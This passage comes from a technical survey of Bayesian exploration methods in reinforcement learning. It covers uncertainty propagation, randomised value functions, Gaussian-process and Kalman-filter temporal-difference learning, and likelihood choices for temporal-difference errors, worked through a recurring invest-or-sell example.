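VPI did much better than Q-value sampling on all three tasks. Its advantage over simpler methods is less clear. IEQL+, which adds a bonus for uncertain actions and passes that bonus back to earlier states, did slightly better than VPI on Chain, but the scores varied too much over ten runs to show which method was better. Strens's ordinary Q-learning, run with different settings, beat VPI on Loop and matched it on Maze. The same kind of Q-learning had done far worse on both tasks in the original comparison, so much of VPI's apparent advantage there came from a weak baseline.

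Strens's own method came close to the best possible score on Chain and Loop. In Maze, Strens helped the agent by telling it which states could follow each state. Strens attributes part of the method's success to keeping one hypothesis for a whole trial, which lets the agent test it with a consistent series of actions.

### Passing uncertainty back

An action can be worth trying even when its immediate results are fully known. Suppose the agent knows the odds of reaching Good and Bad and knows that investing gives a reward of 1, but has never sold. It plans to sell in Good, and its belief about the value of Sell has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean for Invest is then 1 + 0.45 × 7 = 4.15, which is less than the 5 it gets by taking the cash. If the agent counts only uncertainty about the immediate results of investing, its uncertainty about Invest is zero, so it will always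 take the cash and never learn what selling is worth.

If the agent passes its uncertainty back, its belief about Invest has a standard deviation of 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, and with Q-value sampling it invests about 35 per cent of the time. The further away the unknown payoff is, the more steps the uncertainty must be passed back through before it can affect the first choice.

Ordinary training methods can fail to carry uncertainty about the next state's value back to the current state. Osband and colleagues consider an agent whose beliefs about the values of one state and the next are independent normal distributions, X and Y. The agent fits X to Y by minimising the average of (X − Y)², which equals the squared difference between the two means plus the two variances. Making X more certain always reduces this average, so the best fit gives X a variance of zero, however uncertain Y is. Several Bayesian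 methods for neural networks used this loss.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, proposed learning the uncertainty in the same way as values. For a fixed policy, with discounting, their equation is

W(s,a) = w(s,a) + β² E[W(s',a')]

Here w(s,a) is the local uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the flow utility and transition probabilities at that step. It falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of visits. The discount factor is squared because W is a variance. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that W is at least as large as the true variance of the agent's belief if utilities are bounded and the agent can't revisit a state within an episode. In the example, W(Start, Invest) is 0.81 × 25/2 = 10.1, twice the true variance of 5.06, so the agent explores somewhat more than necessary.

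Many earlier methods instead added up standard deviations, as bonuses to flow utility. This exaggerates the uncertainty of long paths. Ten independent payoffs, each with a variance of 0.1, have a total variance of 1 and therefore a standard deviation of 1, but their individual standard deviations add up to 3.16. An agent that uses 3.16 would have to take the long path ten times as often as a one-step alternative before the two bonuses were equal.

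O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced DQN's ε-greedy exploration in Atari games with sampling based on a learned W. The median score rose from 79 to 95 per cent of a human expert's, and to 126 per cent when they trained W on 150-step targets. The theorem's conditions do not hold in these games, so the results support the method as a heuristic.

### Drawing a whole table at once

An agent may fail to reach a distant reward even with the right amount of uncertainty about every action. In *Successor Uncertainties*, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) studied a task that gives a reward of 1 only after L correct choices in a row, with any mistake ending the episode. If the agent's beliefs are independent and symmetric around the same value for both actions in a state, the correct action has the higher sampled value in at most half of the draws. The chance of L correct choices is then at most 1/2ᴸ, or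 about one in a million for 20 choices. This is no better than acting at random, whatever the variances.

The action values in each draw should be consistent with one another, so a draw in which selling is valuable should also make investing valuable. In Janz and colleagues' method, the agent uses temporal differences to learn which later situations each action leads to, and keeps a separate belief about the utilities received there. It then draws one set of utilities and calculates all the action values from it. If the draw raises the utility of Sell by 3, it also raises the value of Invest by 1.35. The method treats the observed transition frequencies as exact, so it can understate the uncertainty.

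On the task with L choices, this method succeeded on large problems, while the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random choice. Its median score on 49 Atari games was about twice the human level, compared with 1.07 times for the uncertainty Bellman equation. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard to explore, where the uncertainty Bellman equation scored about 500.

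Janz and colleagues also show that an agent can explore well without the correct variances. Its choices depend only on which action ranks first in each draw, so doubling every value in a drawn table changes the variances but not the behaviour. But the doubt about Sell must still affect how often Invest ranks first.

The agent must also keep the same draw for a whole episode. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) imagine a boat crossing a grid of N rows and N columns. Only a boat that moves right at every step reaches a chest, which is equally likely to contain treasure or a bomb. Each move right gives a small negative reward. An agent that moves at random needs about 2ᴺ episodes on average to reach the chest, or roughly 10¹⁵ when N is 50. An agent that draws one hypothesis per episode assumes in about half of its episodes that the chest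 holds treasure, and then moves right wherever it knows how. On average, it learns the best policy within 2N episodes, or 100 when N is 50. If it made a new draw at every step, it would keep switching between assuming treasure and assuming a bomb, and would rarely reach the chest. Osband and colleagues criticise Bayesian Q-learning because its Q-value sampling draws new values at every step.

### Randomised value functions and ensembles

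Sampling a complete model and solving it, as Strens did, becomes impractical when there are many states. In *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) instead sampled the value function directly, by adding noise to the data before fitting the function to it.

A single unknown payoff shows why this works. Suppose the agent's initial belief about Sell has a mean of 7 and a variance of 25, and it observes a payoff of 10 with noise that also has a variance of 25. Bayes' rule gives a new mean of 8.5 and a variance of 12.5. The agent can draw from this new belief without applying Bayes' rule by drawing one number from its initial belief, adding random noise with a variance of 25 to the observed 10, and averaging the two. The average has the same mean of 8.5 and the same variance of (25 + 25)/4 = 12.5. This procedure also gives exact draws for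 any weighted sum of features with normal noise, and it suggests an approximation for neural networks, where exact calculation is impossible.

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues trained a network with ten output heads, each estimating the values of all the actions. The agent picks a head at random at the start of each episode and uses its estimates to choose actions until the episode ends. Each head learns from its own estimate of the next state's value. If one head overestimates an untried action, its temporal-difference updates carry the high value back to earlier states, so the agent moves toward that action whenever it uses that head. Disagreement between the heads represents uncertainty about the action values, and the updates spread this uncertainty from later states to earlier ones.

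This agent learned to reach a distant reward through much longer chains of states than an otherwise identical agent that switched heads at every step, or one that combined the heads' choices. On Atari games, it reached human-level scores about 30 per cent faster than DQN on average, but its final performance was similar.

The heads in the Atari experiments all trained on the same data, so their disagreement came mainly from their different random starting weights. These weights can fail to produce disagreement when rewards are rare, because all the heads may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never seen. In their 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues add a different fixed random function to each head. Training fits each head's sum with its random function to the data, but where there are no data, the random functions keep the predictions different. Each function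 serves the same purpose as the draw from the initial belief in the single-payoff example.

### Q-learning with Posterior Sampling

In June 2025, Agrawal and colleagues returned to a table with a separate normal belief for each action, and proved a regret bound for it. Their algorithm, PSQL, is for episodes of fixed length L, and keeps separate entries for each step of the episode. All the means start at L, the largest possible total when no utility exceeds 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

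1. For each action, it draws a value from a normal distribution with the action's current mean and a variance of 64L³/(n+1), where n is the number of times it has taken that action there.
2. It takes the action with the highest draw and observes the utility u and the successor state s'.
3. It finds the action with the highest mean in s', makes several draws from the belief about that action, and adds the largest draw to u to form the target.
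4. It moves the mean for the action it took towards the target, with a step size of (L+1)/(L+n), where n now includes the latest visit.

The last step has a Bayesian interpretation. If the target were an unbiased, normally distributed measurement of Q, Bayes' rule would give a step of 1/n. Agrawal and colleagues show that the larger step follows from a modified Bayes' rule that favours more spread-out beliefs, especially when n is small. The larger step gives less weight to biased early targets.

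The third step solves a problem in the proof, which guarantees only a probability of about 0.14 that a single draw exceeds the true value. If a high enough value at one step depended on a high enough value at the next, the guaranteed probability would shrink exponentially with the length of the episode. Taking the largest of several draws makes a high enough value almost certain. But doing this for every action would let the error terms in the proof grow exponentially, so the agent makes the extra draws only for the action with the highest mean, and only when it calculates the target.

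With S states, A actions and N periods, the resulting regret is at most of order L²√(SAN), ignoring logarithmic factors. This upper bound is L times the known lower bound. PSQL draws its values independently, like the agents that failed on the task with L choices, but its high initial means break the symmetry that caused their failure.

The variance in the theorem is far too large for practical use. With 32-step episodes, it starts at about 2 million, although no total reward can exceed 32. In their experiments, Agrawal and colleagues used a much smaller variance, tuned to the tasks. They mainly tested a simpler version, in which the target uses the largest value after one draw for each action in the next state. On short chains and four-by-four grids, this version had lower regret than two other randomised methods and a method based on optimistic bonuses. It also did better than PSQL, but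 nobody has yet proved a regret bound for it.

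## Gaussian-process and Kalman-filter versions

Bayesian Q-learning and Q-learning with Posterior Sampling keep an independent belief about each action, so learning about selling does not change what the agent believes about investing. An agent with a joint belief also tracks how its uncertainties about different values are related. The temporal-difference identity implies that each period's utility measures the difference between two uncertain values, so this agent can revise its beliefs about both from a single measurement.

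### One utility and two beliefs

Suppose that investing in the running example always leads to Good. The identity then has no average in it:

u = Q(Start, Invest) − 0.9 V(Good)

The agent's beliefs about the two values are independent normal distributions with means of 4 and 6, each with a variance of 4. It therefore expects investing to yield 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −1.4, and this prediction has a variance of 4 + 0.81 × 4 = 7.24. It invests and receives 1, which is 2.4 more than it expected. This difference is the temporal-difference error, 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 4.

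Under Bayes' rule, each mean moves by the error times a gain. The gain is the covariance between that value and the predicted utility, divided by the variance of the predicted utility. The covariance is 4 for Invest and −0.9 × 4 = −3.6 for Good, so the gains are about 0.55 and −0.50. The mean for Invest rises to about 5.33 and the mean for Good falls to about 4.81.

| | Mean for Invest | Mean for Good | Standard deviation for Invest | Standard deviation for Good |
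|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before investing | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| After a utility of 1 | 5.33 | 4.81 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| After learning that Good is worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

After the first observation, the agent's beliefs about the two values are perfectly correlated. The agent still doesn't know either value, but it knows that Invest is worth exactly 1 + 0.9 V(Good) because the measurement had no noise. When it learns that Good is worth 10, its estimate for Invest rises to 10 without another visit to Start.

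The one-step rule with a step size of 0.55 would also have raised the estimate for Invest to 5.33 but left the estimate for Good at 6. After learning that Good is worth 10, the agent would have kept its estimate of 5.33 for Invest until it invested again, which would have raised the estimate only to about 7.9.

Investing lowers the estimate for Good, even though the agent has not yet seen what happens there, because of the agent's earlier belief about Invest. If Invest is worth about 4 and yields 1 immediately, Good should be worth about 3.3, and the update combines this with the direct estimate of 6. This makes sense only if the agent had some reason to believe the 4. If the 4 was an arbitrary starting value, the agent should give it a large variance. With a variance of 400, the same observation raises Invest to 6.38 and lowers Good only to 5.98, which is almost the same result as the one-step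 rule with a step size of 1.

Ilut and Valchev use an update of this kind in their economic model.

### Beliefs about a whole value function

A joint belief needs a covariance for every pair of values, and a problem with continuous states has infinitely many pairs. A Gaussian process supplies these covariances with a formula. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A mean for each point and a covariance function k(s,s'), called the kernel, specify it completely. A common choice of kernel is

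k(s,s') = c exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the two states, c is the variance of the belief about any single value, and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With ℓ = 0.2, the values of two states 0.2 apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at a distance of 0.6 the correlation is about 0.01. Experience in one state therefore changes the agent's beliefs about its neighbours.

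Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003), in *Bayes Meets Bellman*, combined a Gaussian process with the temporal-difference identity to learn the values of a fixed policy. If R lists the utilities along a path and V lists the values of the states on it, their model is

R = HV + N

Each row of the matrix H has a 1 for the state the agent left and a −β for the state it entered, and N is noise. Let m and K be the mean and covariance of the agent's belief about V before it sees the utilities, and let Σ be the covariance of the noise. The new mean is then

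m + KHᵀ (HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹ (R − Hm)

The update with two beliefs is the smallest case of this formula. In that case, HKHᵀ is 7.24, Σ is zero, KHᵀ has entries 4 and −3.6, and R − Hm is the error of 2.4. With a kernel, the same formula also gives a mean and a variance for states the agent has never visited.

### What random transitions do to the estimates

The 2003 model assumes white noise, independent from one period to the next, with the same variance in every period. These assumptions suit deterministic transitions but not random ones.

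In the original example, where investing leads to Good or Bad with equal probability, the model's estimates become wrong even if the agent starts with independent beliefs centred on the true values. After Good the error is 4.5, so the agent raises its estimate for Invest and lowers the one for Good. After Bad the error is −4.5, so it lowers its estimate for Invest and raises the one for Bad. The changes to Invest cancel on average, but each investment pushes the estimates for Good and Bad towards each other, and only the payoffs in those states push them apart. An agent that always invests, and sells when it can, ends up with the values that minimise the average squared temporal-difference error, 7.8 for Good and 2.2 for Bad. Engel and colleagues noticed this effect in their first experiments and called it a "dampening" of the estimates.

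Their 2005 model keeps the equation R = HV + N and changes only the noise. The return G(t) from the state at time t equals its value V(t) plus a deviation Δ(t), which is due to chance and averages zero. Putting V + Δ in place of each return in G(t) = u(t) + β G(t+1) and rearranging gives

u(t) = V(t) − β V(t+1) + N(t), where N(t) = Δ(t) − β Δ(t+1)

Engel and colleagues assume that the deviations are independent and, for simplicity, that they all have the same variance σ². Each noise term then has a variance of (1 + β²)σ². Neighbouring terms share a deviation, since Δ(t+1) appears in N(t) with a weight of −β and in N(t+1) with a weight of 1. Their covariance is therefore −βσ². Terms further apart have no deviation in common, so their covariance is zero. For an episode of three periods, the covariances are:

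| | N(1) | N(2) | N(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1) | (1 + β²)σ² | −βσ² | 0 |
| N(2) | −βσ² | (1 + β²)σ² | −βσ² |
| N(3) | 0 | −βσ² | σ² |

The last variance is only σ² because nothing follows the final period. The matrix is tridiagonal, meaning that its nonzero entries are all on the diagonal or next to it.

### The link with Monte Carlo learning

The new noise has a simple consequence. If the agent multiplies the equation for each later period by the matching power of β and adds them all up, every intermediate value and deviation cancels:

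u(t) + β u(t+1) + β² u(t+2) + … = V(t) + Δ(t)

For an agent that invests and then sells, adding 0.9 times the second equation to the first eliminates V(Good) and gives 10 = Q(Start, Invest) + Δ. The left-hand side is the full return, and the deviations on the right are independent. At the end of an episode, the 2005 model therefore gives exactly the same beliefs as a Gaussian process fitted to Monte Carlo returns. Writing the model one period at a time lets the agent update its beliefs during the episode.

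The equivalence assumes that the deviations are independent, as if the agent had measured the return from each state in a separate run. But returns along a single path share rewards. If a chain of ten states ends in one random payoff, all ten returns contain that payoff. Without discounting, an agent that believes the ten states share one unknown value would treat these returns as ten independent measurements and calculate about a tenth of the correct variance. Engel and colleagues concede that the assumption is clearly wrong in most realistic problems, but note that Monte Carlo estimates still converge to the true values.

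The overlap removes the correlation between neighbouring noise terms. With the true values, N(t) is the temporal-difference error, which averages zero whatever happened earlier, so errors in successive periods are uncorrelated, as the 2003 model assumes. That model's estimates are still biased because the noise depends on which successor the agent reaches. The 2005 model removes the bias by fitting complete returns, which do not contain the successor's estimated value.

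This correction has a drawback, as the eight episodes with states A and B show. With vague, independent initial beliefs, the 2003 model values both states at 3/4, as one-step learning does, while the 2005 model does not use the link from A to B and values A at 0, as Monte Carlo learning does. Similarly, under the 2005 model, an agent that has completed an episode of investing and selling learns nothing more about Invest from later visits to Good, unless the kernel treats Start and Good as similar.

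There are also models between the two. LSTD(λ) is a version of TD(λ) that solves for the weights of a value formula directly instead of adjusting them in steps. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Methods*, Engel, Mannor and Meir show that it finds the weights that make the observed utilities most probable under R = HV + N, with a noise covariance that depends on λ. They could not justify that covariance theoretically, so a user still has to choose λ by experiment. They prefer their own version with λ = 1 to the corresponding LSTD because the initial beliefs keep it from overfitting when data are scarce.

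### Keeping the calculation small

The exact calculation becomes slower as the agent gathers data. After t steps, each update takes time and memory proportional to t², so an agent with 10,000 observations has to maintain a matrix of 100 million numbers. Engel and colleagues limit this growth with a dictionary of representative states. When the agent reaches a new state, it calculates the variance that would remain in its estimate of that state's value if it knew the value of every dictionary state exactly. It adds the new state only if this variance exceeds a threshold.

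For example, suppose the kernel has c = 10 and ℓ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and the dictionary contains one state. A new state 0.05 away has a leftover variance of about 0.6, so the agent adds it. At a distance of 0.02, the leftover variance is just under 0.1, so the agent leaves the new state out and expresses its value in terms of the stored state's value. Several states together predict a new value much better than one does, so the dictionary eventually stops growing. If it stops at 160 states, the matrix has only 25,600 numbers.

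### GPSARSA

GPSARSA, which Engel and colleagues introduced with the 2005 model, extends the joint belief to action values by treating each state-action pair as a single state, as Sarsa does. The agent usually takes the action whose value has the highest mean.

The kernel now has to measure how similar two state–action pairs are. Engel and colleagues multiply a kernel for states by a kernel for actions. If they added the two instead, each action value would be a number for the state plus a number for the action, so the same action would look best in every state. For an agent that can move in any direction, they use an action kernel that is linear in the cosine of the angle between two directions. It falls from 1 for identical directions to a constant b, between 0 and 1, for opposite ones. The agent can then calculate the best direction with a formula, without searching.

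They tested GPSARSA in a maze on a unit square. The agent moved in steps of length 0.1, with a random error of up to 30 degrees in its direction, and received −1 per step until it reached the goal. It learned for 200 episodes of at most 100 steps, and its dictionary levelled off at 150 to 160 state–action pairs. The paper shows the map of values, their variances and the policy from one run, but doesn't compare them with another method's, so the experiment shows that GPSARSA can work, but not how well. The agent explored with an ε-greedy rule and didn't use its variances. The researchers suggested that it could instead try the direction whose value is most uncertain.

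A second experiment compared the two noise models on a line of ten states. The agent started at the left end and moved right with a fixed probability, otherwise left. It received a reward of about 1 per step until it reached the right end. When it always moved right, both models reached the same low error after 400 episodes. When the probability of moving right was lower, the 2003 model settled on wrong values well before the hundredth episode, so more data would not have helped, while the 2005 model's estimates remained consistent with the true values. Engel and colleagues also mention preliminary results on controlling a simulated octopus arm with 88 state variables, which suggest that the approach can work on larger problems.

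GPSARSA changes its policy as it learns, so the values it estimates also change, but its model weights old and new observations equally.

### Kalman temporal differences

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates a hidden quantity that changes over time from indirect and noisy measurements. Geist and Pietquin (2010), in *Kalman Temporal Differences*, apply it to action values. The hidden quantity is a list θ of parameters, which can be the entries of a table or the weights of a formula, and each period's utility is a measurement:

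θ(t) = θ(t−1) + random change

u(t) = Q(s,a) − β × (value of the successor) + noise

Each period, the agent increases the variances in its belief to allow for the random change. It then predicts the utility, calculates how each parameter covaries with that prediction, and corrects each parameter by its gain times the temporal-difference error. As in the example with two beliefs, the gain is the parameter's covariance with the prediction divided by the prediction's variance, except that measurement noise now adds to that variance. With a noise variance of 20.25, the gains of 0.55 and −0.50 would fall to about 0.15 and −0.13. Geist and Pietquin describe the gain as a set of adaptive learning rates.

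The filter also shows when the usual step sizes are appropriate. Suppose the agent measures a single value directly, starting with no useful prior belief. If the value never changes, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in a plain average. If the value drifts, the gain stops falling at some level, which is 0.1 when the variance of the drift per period is 1/90 of the variance of the measurement noise. A constant step of 0.1 is therefore the best long-run choice for values that drift at that rate. Random drift only roughly describes how values change when an agent improves its policy, but Geist and Pietquin argue that the true pattern is generally impossible to model.

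The calculation does not require normal distributions. Given the means and variances of the noise, the filter finds the estimate with the smallest expected squared error among those that correct the old estimate in proportion to the prediction error. If the distributions are normal and the measurement is a linear function of the parameters, this estimate is also the exact Bayesian answer.

Q-learning needs an extra step because its target contains a maximum, which is not linear. Suppose the agent knows that Wait is worth 4 and believes that Sell is worth 7 with a standard deviation of 5. The expected value of Good is about 7.8, not 7, because the agent will wait if it learns that selling is worth less than 4. Geist and Pietquin approximate this kind of expected value with the unscented transform, which evaluates the formula at a few chosen points. A common version uses 7, 15.7 and −1.7 for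 the value of Sell, with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The corresponding values of Good are 7, 15.7 and 4, and their weighted average is about 7.9.

The filter also assumes white noise, so it has the same bias as the 2003 Gaussian-process model when transitions are random. Geist and Pietquin extend the filter with the tridiagonal noise, which removes the bias by again fitting complete returns. Like Monte Carlo learning, the extended filter evaluates the policy the agent followed, not the best one. *Eligibility Traces through Colored Noises* generalises the noise with a factor like the λ of TD(λ). The bias disappears when the factor is 1 and is smaller at intermediate values.

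Memory limits all of these methods. A filter with 1,000 parameters needs a covariance matrix of a million entries, and a neural network with a million weights would need a trillion.

### A generalised filter

Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić (2026), in *Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to beliefs that are not normal and to corrections that are not proportional to the error. They start from the fact that the best estimate of a value, given an observed utility, is its conditional expectation, which is some function φ of that utility. The agent represents its belief by a large sample of possible values. For each one, it calculates the utility that the value would predict, and then makes the correction

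new value = old value + φ(observed utility) − φ(predicted utility)

If φ is a straight line, its slope is the Kalman gain and the average correction is the usual temporal-difference update. The function φ could also be a polynomial or a neural network.

A second correction adjusts the spread of the sample. In the ordinary filter with fixed noise, the variance left after a linear measurement does not depend on what the agent observes, but it can when the problem contains a maximum. Suppose the agent knows that Wait is worth 4. If it learns that Good is worth 10, Sell must be worth exactly 10, but if it learns that Good is worth 4, Sell could be worth anything up to 4. Arnaoutis and colleagues therefore estimate the remaining covariance as a separate function of the observed utility and rescale the sample to match it.

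Their first test used a mass on a damped spring, for which control theory gives the exact values. With a sample of 1,000, the filter approached these values faster and more steadily than ordinary temporal-difference learning with a constant step size of 0.1. One of the three weights was almost exactly right after about 600 episodes. The problem suits the filter because movement is deterministic and the value formula can represent the exact answer. The researchers also tried only one step size for the ordinary method.

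They then let the agent push the mass and learn action values with a Sarsa version of the filter. Over 5,000 episodes, the filter's six weights came close to the exact solution, but the true value sometimes lay outside the filter's range of plausible values. Arnaoutis and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The exact solution describes an agent that never acts at random, whereas this agent's policy kept changing as it explored less, and the filter modeled the values as fixed. An agent that used these variances to decide what to try could therefore stop exploring too early.

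Updating a sample of 1,000 takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to describe each weight by a polynomial in a few standard random variables. With 28 coefficients per weight, this gave similar variances and ran about five times faster. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of weights, so the approach only suits fairly small problems.

The second test was a simulated square cavity of fluid with one hot wall and one cold wall. The agent could make each of ten segments of the hot wall warmer or cooler, giving 1,024 combinations. Its goal was to reduce the heat carried by the moving fluid, as measured by the Nusselt number, which was 2.23 with uniform heating. The filter and ordinary temporal-difference learning both reduced it to about 0.63. The ordinary method needed a schedule of step sizes found by trial and error, while the filter calculated its own gains from an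 assumed noise level and initial belief. However, this problem has only one state and a discount factor of zero, so the target contains no successor value and the test could not assess learning from later estimates. Neither test had random transitions, and both used a linear φ, so the experiments did not test the nonlinear corrections.

These problems are linear, so the correction to the spread should have made almost no difference, and the researchers could check it against the ordinary filter. The two agreed at first, but numerical errors dominated once the variances became very small. On the spring problem, the corrected belief was too narrow with a sample of 1,000 and closer to the right width with 10,000. In the cavity, adding a little artificial noise to the weights kept the two versions closer but made it harder for the estimate to converge to the exact value.

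## Which probability model a temporal difference supports

A Bayesian agent needs a likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the observed data for each candidate set of action values. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, the agent's initial belief, and rescales the result to give the posterior, its belief after seeing the data. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent can explore too little or too much even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

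### The normal model for errors

Most Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning assume that temporal-difference errors come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation σ. For n recorded transitions, the likelihood of a candidate is then proportional to

exp(−(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)/(2σ²))

Under this model, the most likely candidate is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, so the model is a natural Bayesian extension of DQN's squared-error loss. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, suggest that researchers have used it mainly for convenience.

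The value of σ determines how quickly the agent becomes certain, and a single value rarely suits every action. In the running example, the true values give an error of zero for Sell and an error of 4.5 or −4.5 for Invest. With σ = 4.5, an agent with a vague prior would have to sell 81 times before its uncertainty about Sell fell to 0.5, although selling always yields exactly 10. With σ = 0.5, a single investment that led to Bad would lead it to estimate Invest at about 1, nine standard deviations below the true value of 5.5.

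Guo and colleagues object that the target also contains an estimate that keeps changing. If the agent invests and reaches Good while it values Good at 4, the transition counts as measuring the value of Invest at 4.6. If its estimate for Good later rises to 10, the same transition counts as measuring Invest at 10. The likelihood has changed although the agent has no new data about investing, so it is unclear what the successive posteriors describe.

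The model also leaves out the agent's uncertainty about that estimate, so, like moment updating, it makes the agent overconfident. If investing always leads to Good and σ = 1, the agent's uncertainty about Invest falls to 0.1 after 100 visits, no matter how uncertain it still is about Good.

Finally, when the next state is random, the errors are not normally distributed. With the true values, the error for Invest is never close to zero, where a normal distribution with mean zero is highest. Dearden and colleagues argued in 1998 that returns should be roughly normal because each is the sum of many random utilities. Van der Vaart and colleagues reply that many test problems end after a limited number of steps and give a reward of zero most of the time. The values of successive states also include the same later rewards, so their difference need not be normal even if each value is.

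### Sharpened posteriors

If the prior and likelihood were right, the posterior should in theory give the best average performance without adjustment. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested this by raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. For a normal posterior, this multiplies the variance by T, so a temperature of 0.1 reduces a standard deviation of 4.5 to about 1.4. At T = 0, only the most probable weights remain. An improvement at temperatures below 1 is called a cold posterior effect, and researchers had already found one in image classification and other supervised learning.

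The test agent was a Bayesian version of PQN. It ran ten sampling chains in parallel, each producing a set of network weights, and repeatedly picked one set at random to follow for several steps. The researchers tuned its settings for a temperature of T = 1 on Breakout, then kept them fixed while testing temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Across 50 runs, lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on Breakout.

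They also used Deep Sea, a benchmark based on the grid where a boat must keep moving right to reach a chest. The agent with T = 0 again had an advantage over 40 runs of 200,000 episodes. This is surprising in a test of exploration, because sharpening the posterior understates uncertainty. But the ten chains can still settle on different weights at T = 0, so the agent keeps some of the disagreement that drives its exploration.

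### Testing the shape of the errors

To test the likelihood directly, van der Vaart and colleagues trained ordinary Q-learning agents in 19 environments and collected 8,192 temporal-difference errors from each after 50 million steps. They rescaled the errors to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then measured the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the one each model predicted. They repeated the experiment ten times. In every environment, they could reject both a normal and a logistic distribution at the 5 per cent level. (The paper's appendix describes the second distribution as a Laplace, which has a sharper peak.)

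With so many errors, a gap of about one percentage point is enough to reject the normal distribution, so rejection alone does not show that the normal distribution is a bad approximation. A bigger problem is that the shapes varied widely between environments, even after rescaling, so no single standard distribution is likely to suit them all.

The logistic distribution was a plausible candidate because of the maximum in Q-learning's target. The largest of many noisy estimates often approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) found that errors from a simulated running task were skewed and closer to a Gumbel than to a normal distribution. *LLQL* (2023) derives a logistic distribution for the errors by assuming that the initial estimates follow Gumbel distributions. A temporal-difference error is the difference between two estimates, and the difference between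 two independent Gumbel variables of equal spread is logistic. In a neural network, however, the two estimates share weights, and *Extreme Q-Learning* acknowledges that this may weaken the pattern.

### Better priors and better-fitting likelihoods

The prior was easier to improve. Van der Vaart and colleagues examined the weights of networks trained in 18 environments and found more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. A Laplace distribution fitted the weights much better. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation, with no other changes, significantly improved the agent's scores at T = 1 over 30 runs.

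They also learned a prior for each layer of the network from the weights of agents trained in environments outside MinAtar. This raised the scores again and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix. Neither prior made much difference at T = 0, so a poor prior probably explains part of the cold posterior effect.

Fitting the likelihood to the errors was less successful. For each game, the researchers fitted a distribution to the errors of an agent that had already learned to play it, then trained a new agent with that distribution, over ten runs. The new agent learned nothing in Asterix. In the other three games, agents now scored higher at T = 1 than at T = 0, and the researchers say this closes the cold posterior gap. But at both temperatures the scores were far below those of agents that had only the learned prior, so the higher scores at T =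 1 are weak evidence that the new likelihood was better.

The fitted distributions had a sharp peak because a trained agent makes mostly small errors. An untrained agent makes much larger ones, which can produce very large updates under a likelihood with such a peak. Even a perfect fit would correct only the assumed shape of the error distribution, because the target would still contain a changing estimate.

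### Likelihoods from the Bellman equations

Guo and colleagues and Ho and colleagues instead build the likelihood from the temporal-difference identity. A candidate table Q predicts that the average utility of an action is

g(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[max Q(s',a')]

The likelihood is the probability of the observed utilities, assuming they vary around these predictions. A candidate therefore has to satisfy the Bellman optimality equations for the actions the agent has tried, apart from noise in the utilities. Both papers study undiscounted problems with a goal state, but the same likelihood works with discounting.

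The same candidate table supplies the value of the action and the values of its successors, so the likelihood doesn't depend on a separate, changing estimate. Uncertainty about the successors is part of the joint belief about the whole table. Averaging over successors also removes the noise from random transitions. This likelihood therefore answers all three objections to the normal model if the agent can calculate that average and the likelihood correctly describes any noise in the utilities.

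If the utilities have no noise, as in the running example, the likelihood is degenerate because any candidate that misses an observed utility even slightly is impossible. For the agent that has tried everything except Sell, the remaining candidates form a line in five-dimensional space. The value x of selling varies along this line, which bends at x = 4, where Sell overtakes Wait. A line has no volume, so the posterior has no ordinary density in this space, and a sampler that makes random moves will almost never land on the line.

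Ho and colleagues derive the correct density on such lines and surfaces. For tables, they prove that each newly tried action removes one dimension of uncertainty. If the action values in the example have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the posterior probability that x is above 8.9, the level at which investing beats taking the cash, is about 15 per cent. An agent that draws one table from the posterior per episode would therefore invest in about 15 per cent of episodes, planning to sell if it reached Good. It would make its first sale after about 13 episodes on average, while an ε-greedy agent that prefers Cash and Wait sells about once in 800 episodes.

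### What artificial noise does

To make sampling easier, both papers treat each utility as a measurement with normal noise of standard deviation ε, even when the real utility has no noise. This spreads the posterior from the line into the space around it. As ε shrinks, the approximation approaches the exact posterior.

Guo and colleagues show that too much artificial noise can reverse a choice even after the agent has tried everything. Suppose one route pays 5 and then nothing, while another pays 1 and then 4.5, without discounting. The second route is better by 0.5. If each prior has mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the posterior means rank the routes by

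(1 + ε²/τ²) × first payment + second payment

The artificial noise gives extra weight to the first payment. When ε²/τ² is above 1/8, the agent is more likely to choose the worse route. If τ is 10, this happens when ε is above about 3.5.

Artificial noise can also favour policies that never reach the goal. In an example from Ho and colleagues, an agent has two actions, each with a utility of −1. Stay returns it to the same state, and Leave takes it to the goal. Without discounting, Leave is worth −1 and Stay is worth −2. A candidate that ranks Stay above Leave implies a utility of Q(Stay) − Q(Stay) = 0 for staying, but the agent received −1, so the exact likelihood rules this candidate out.

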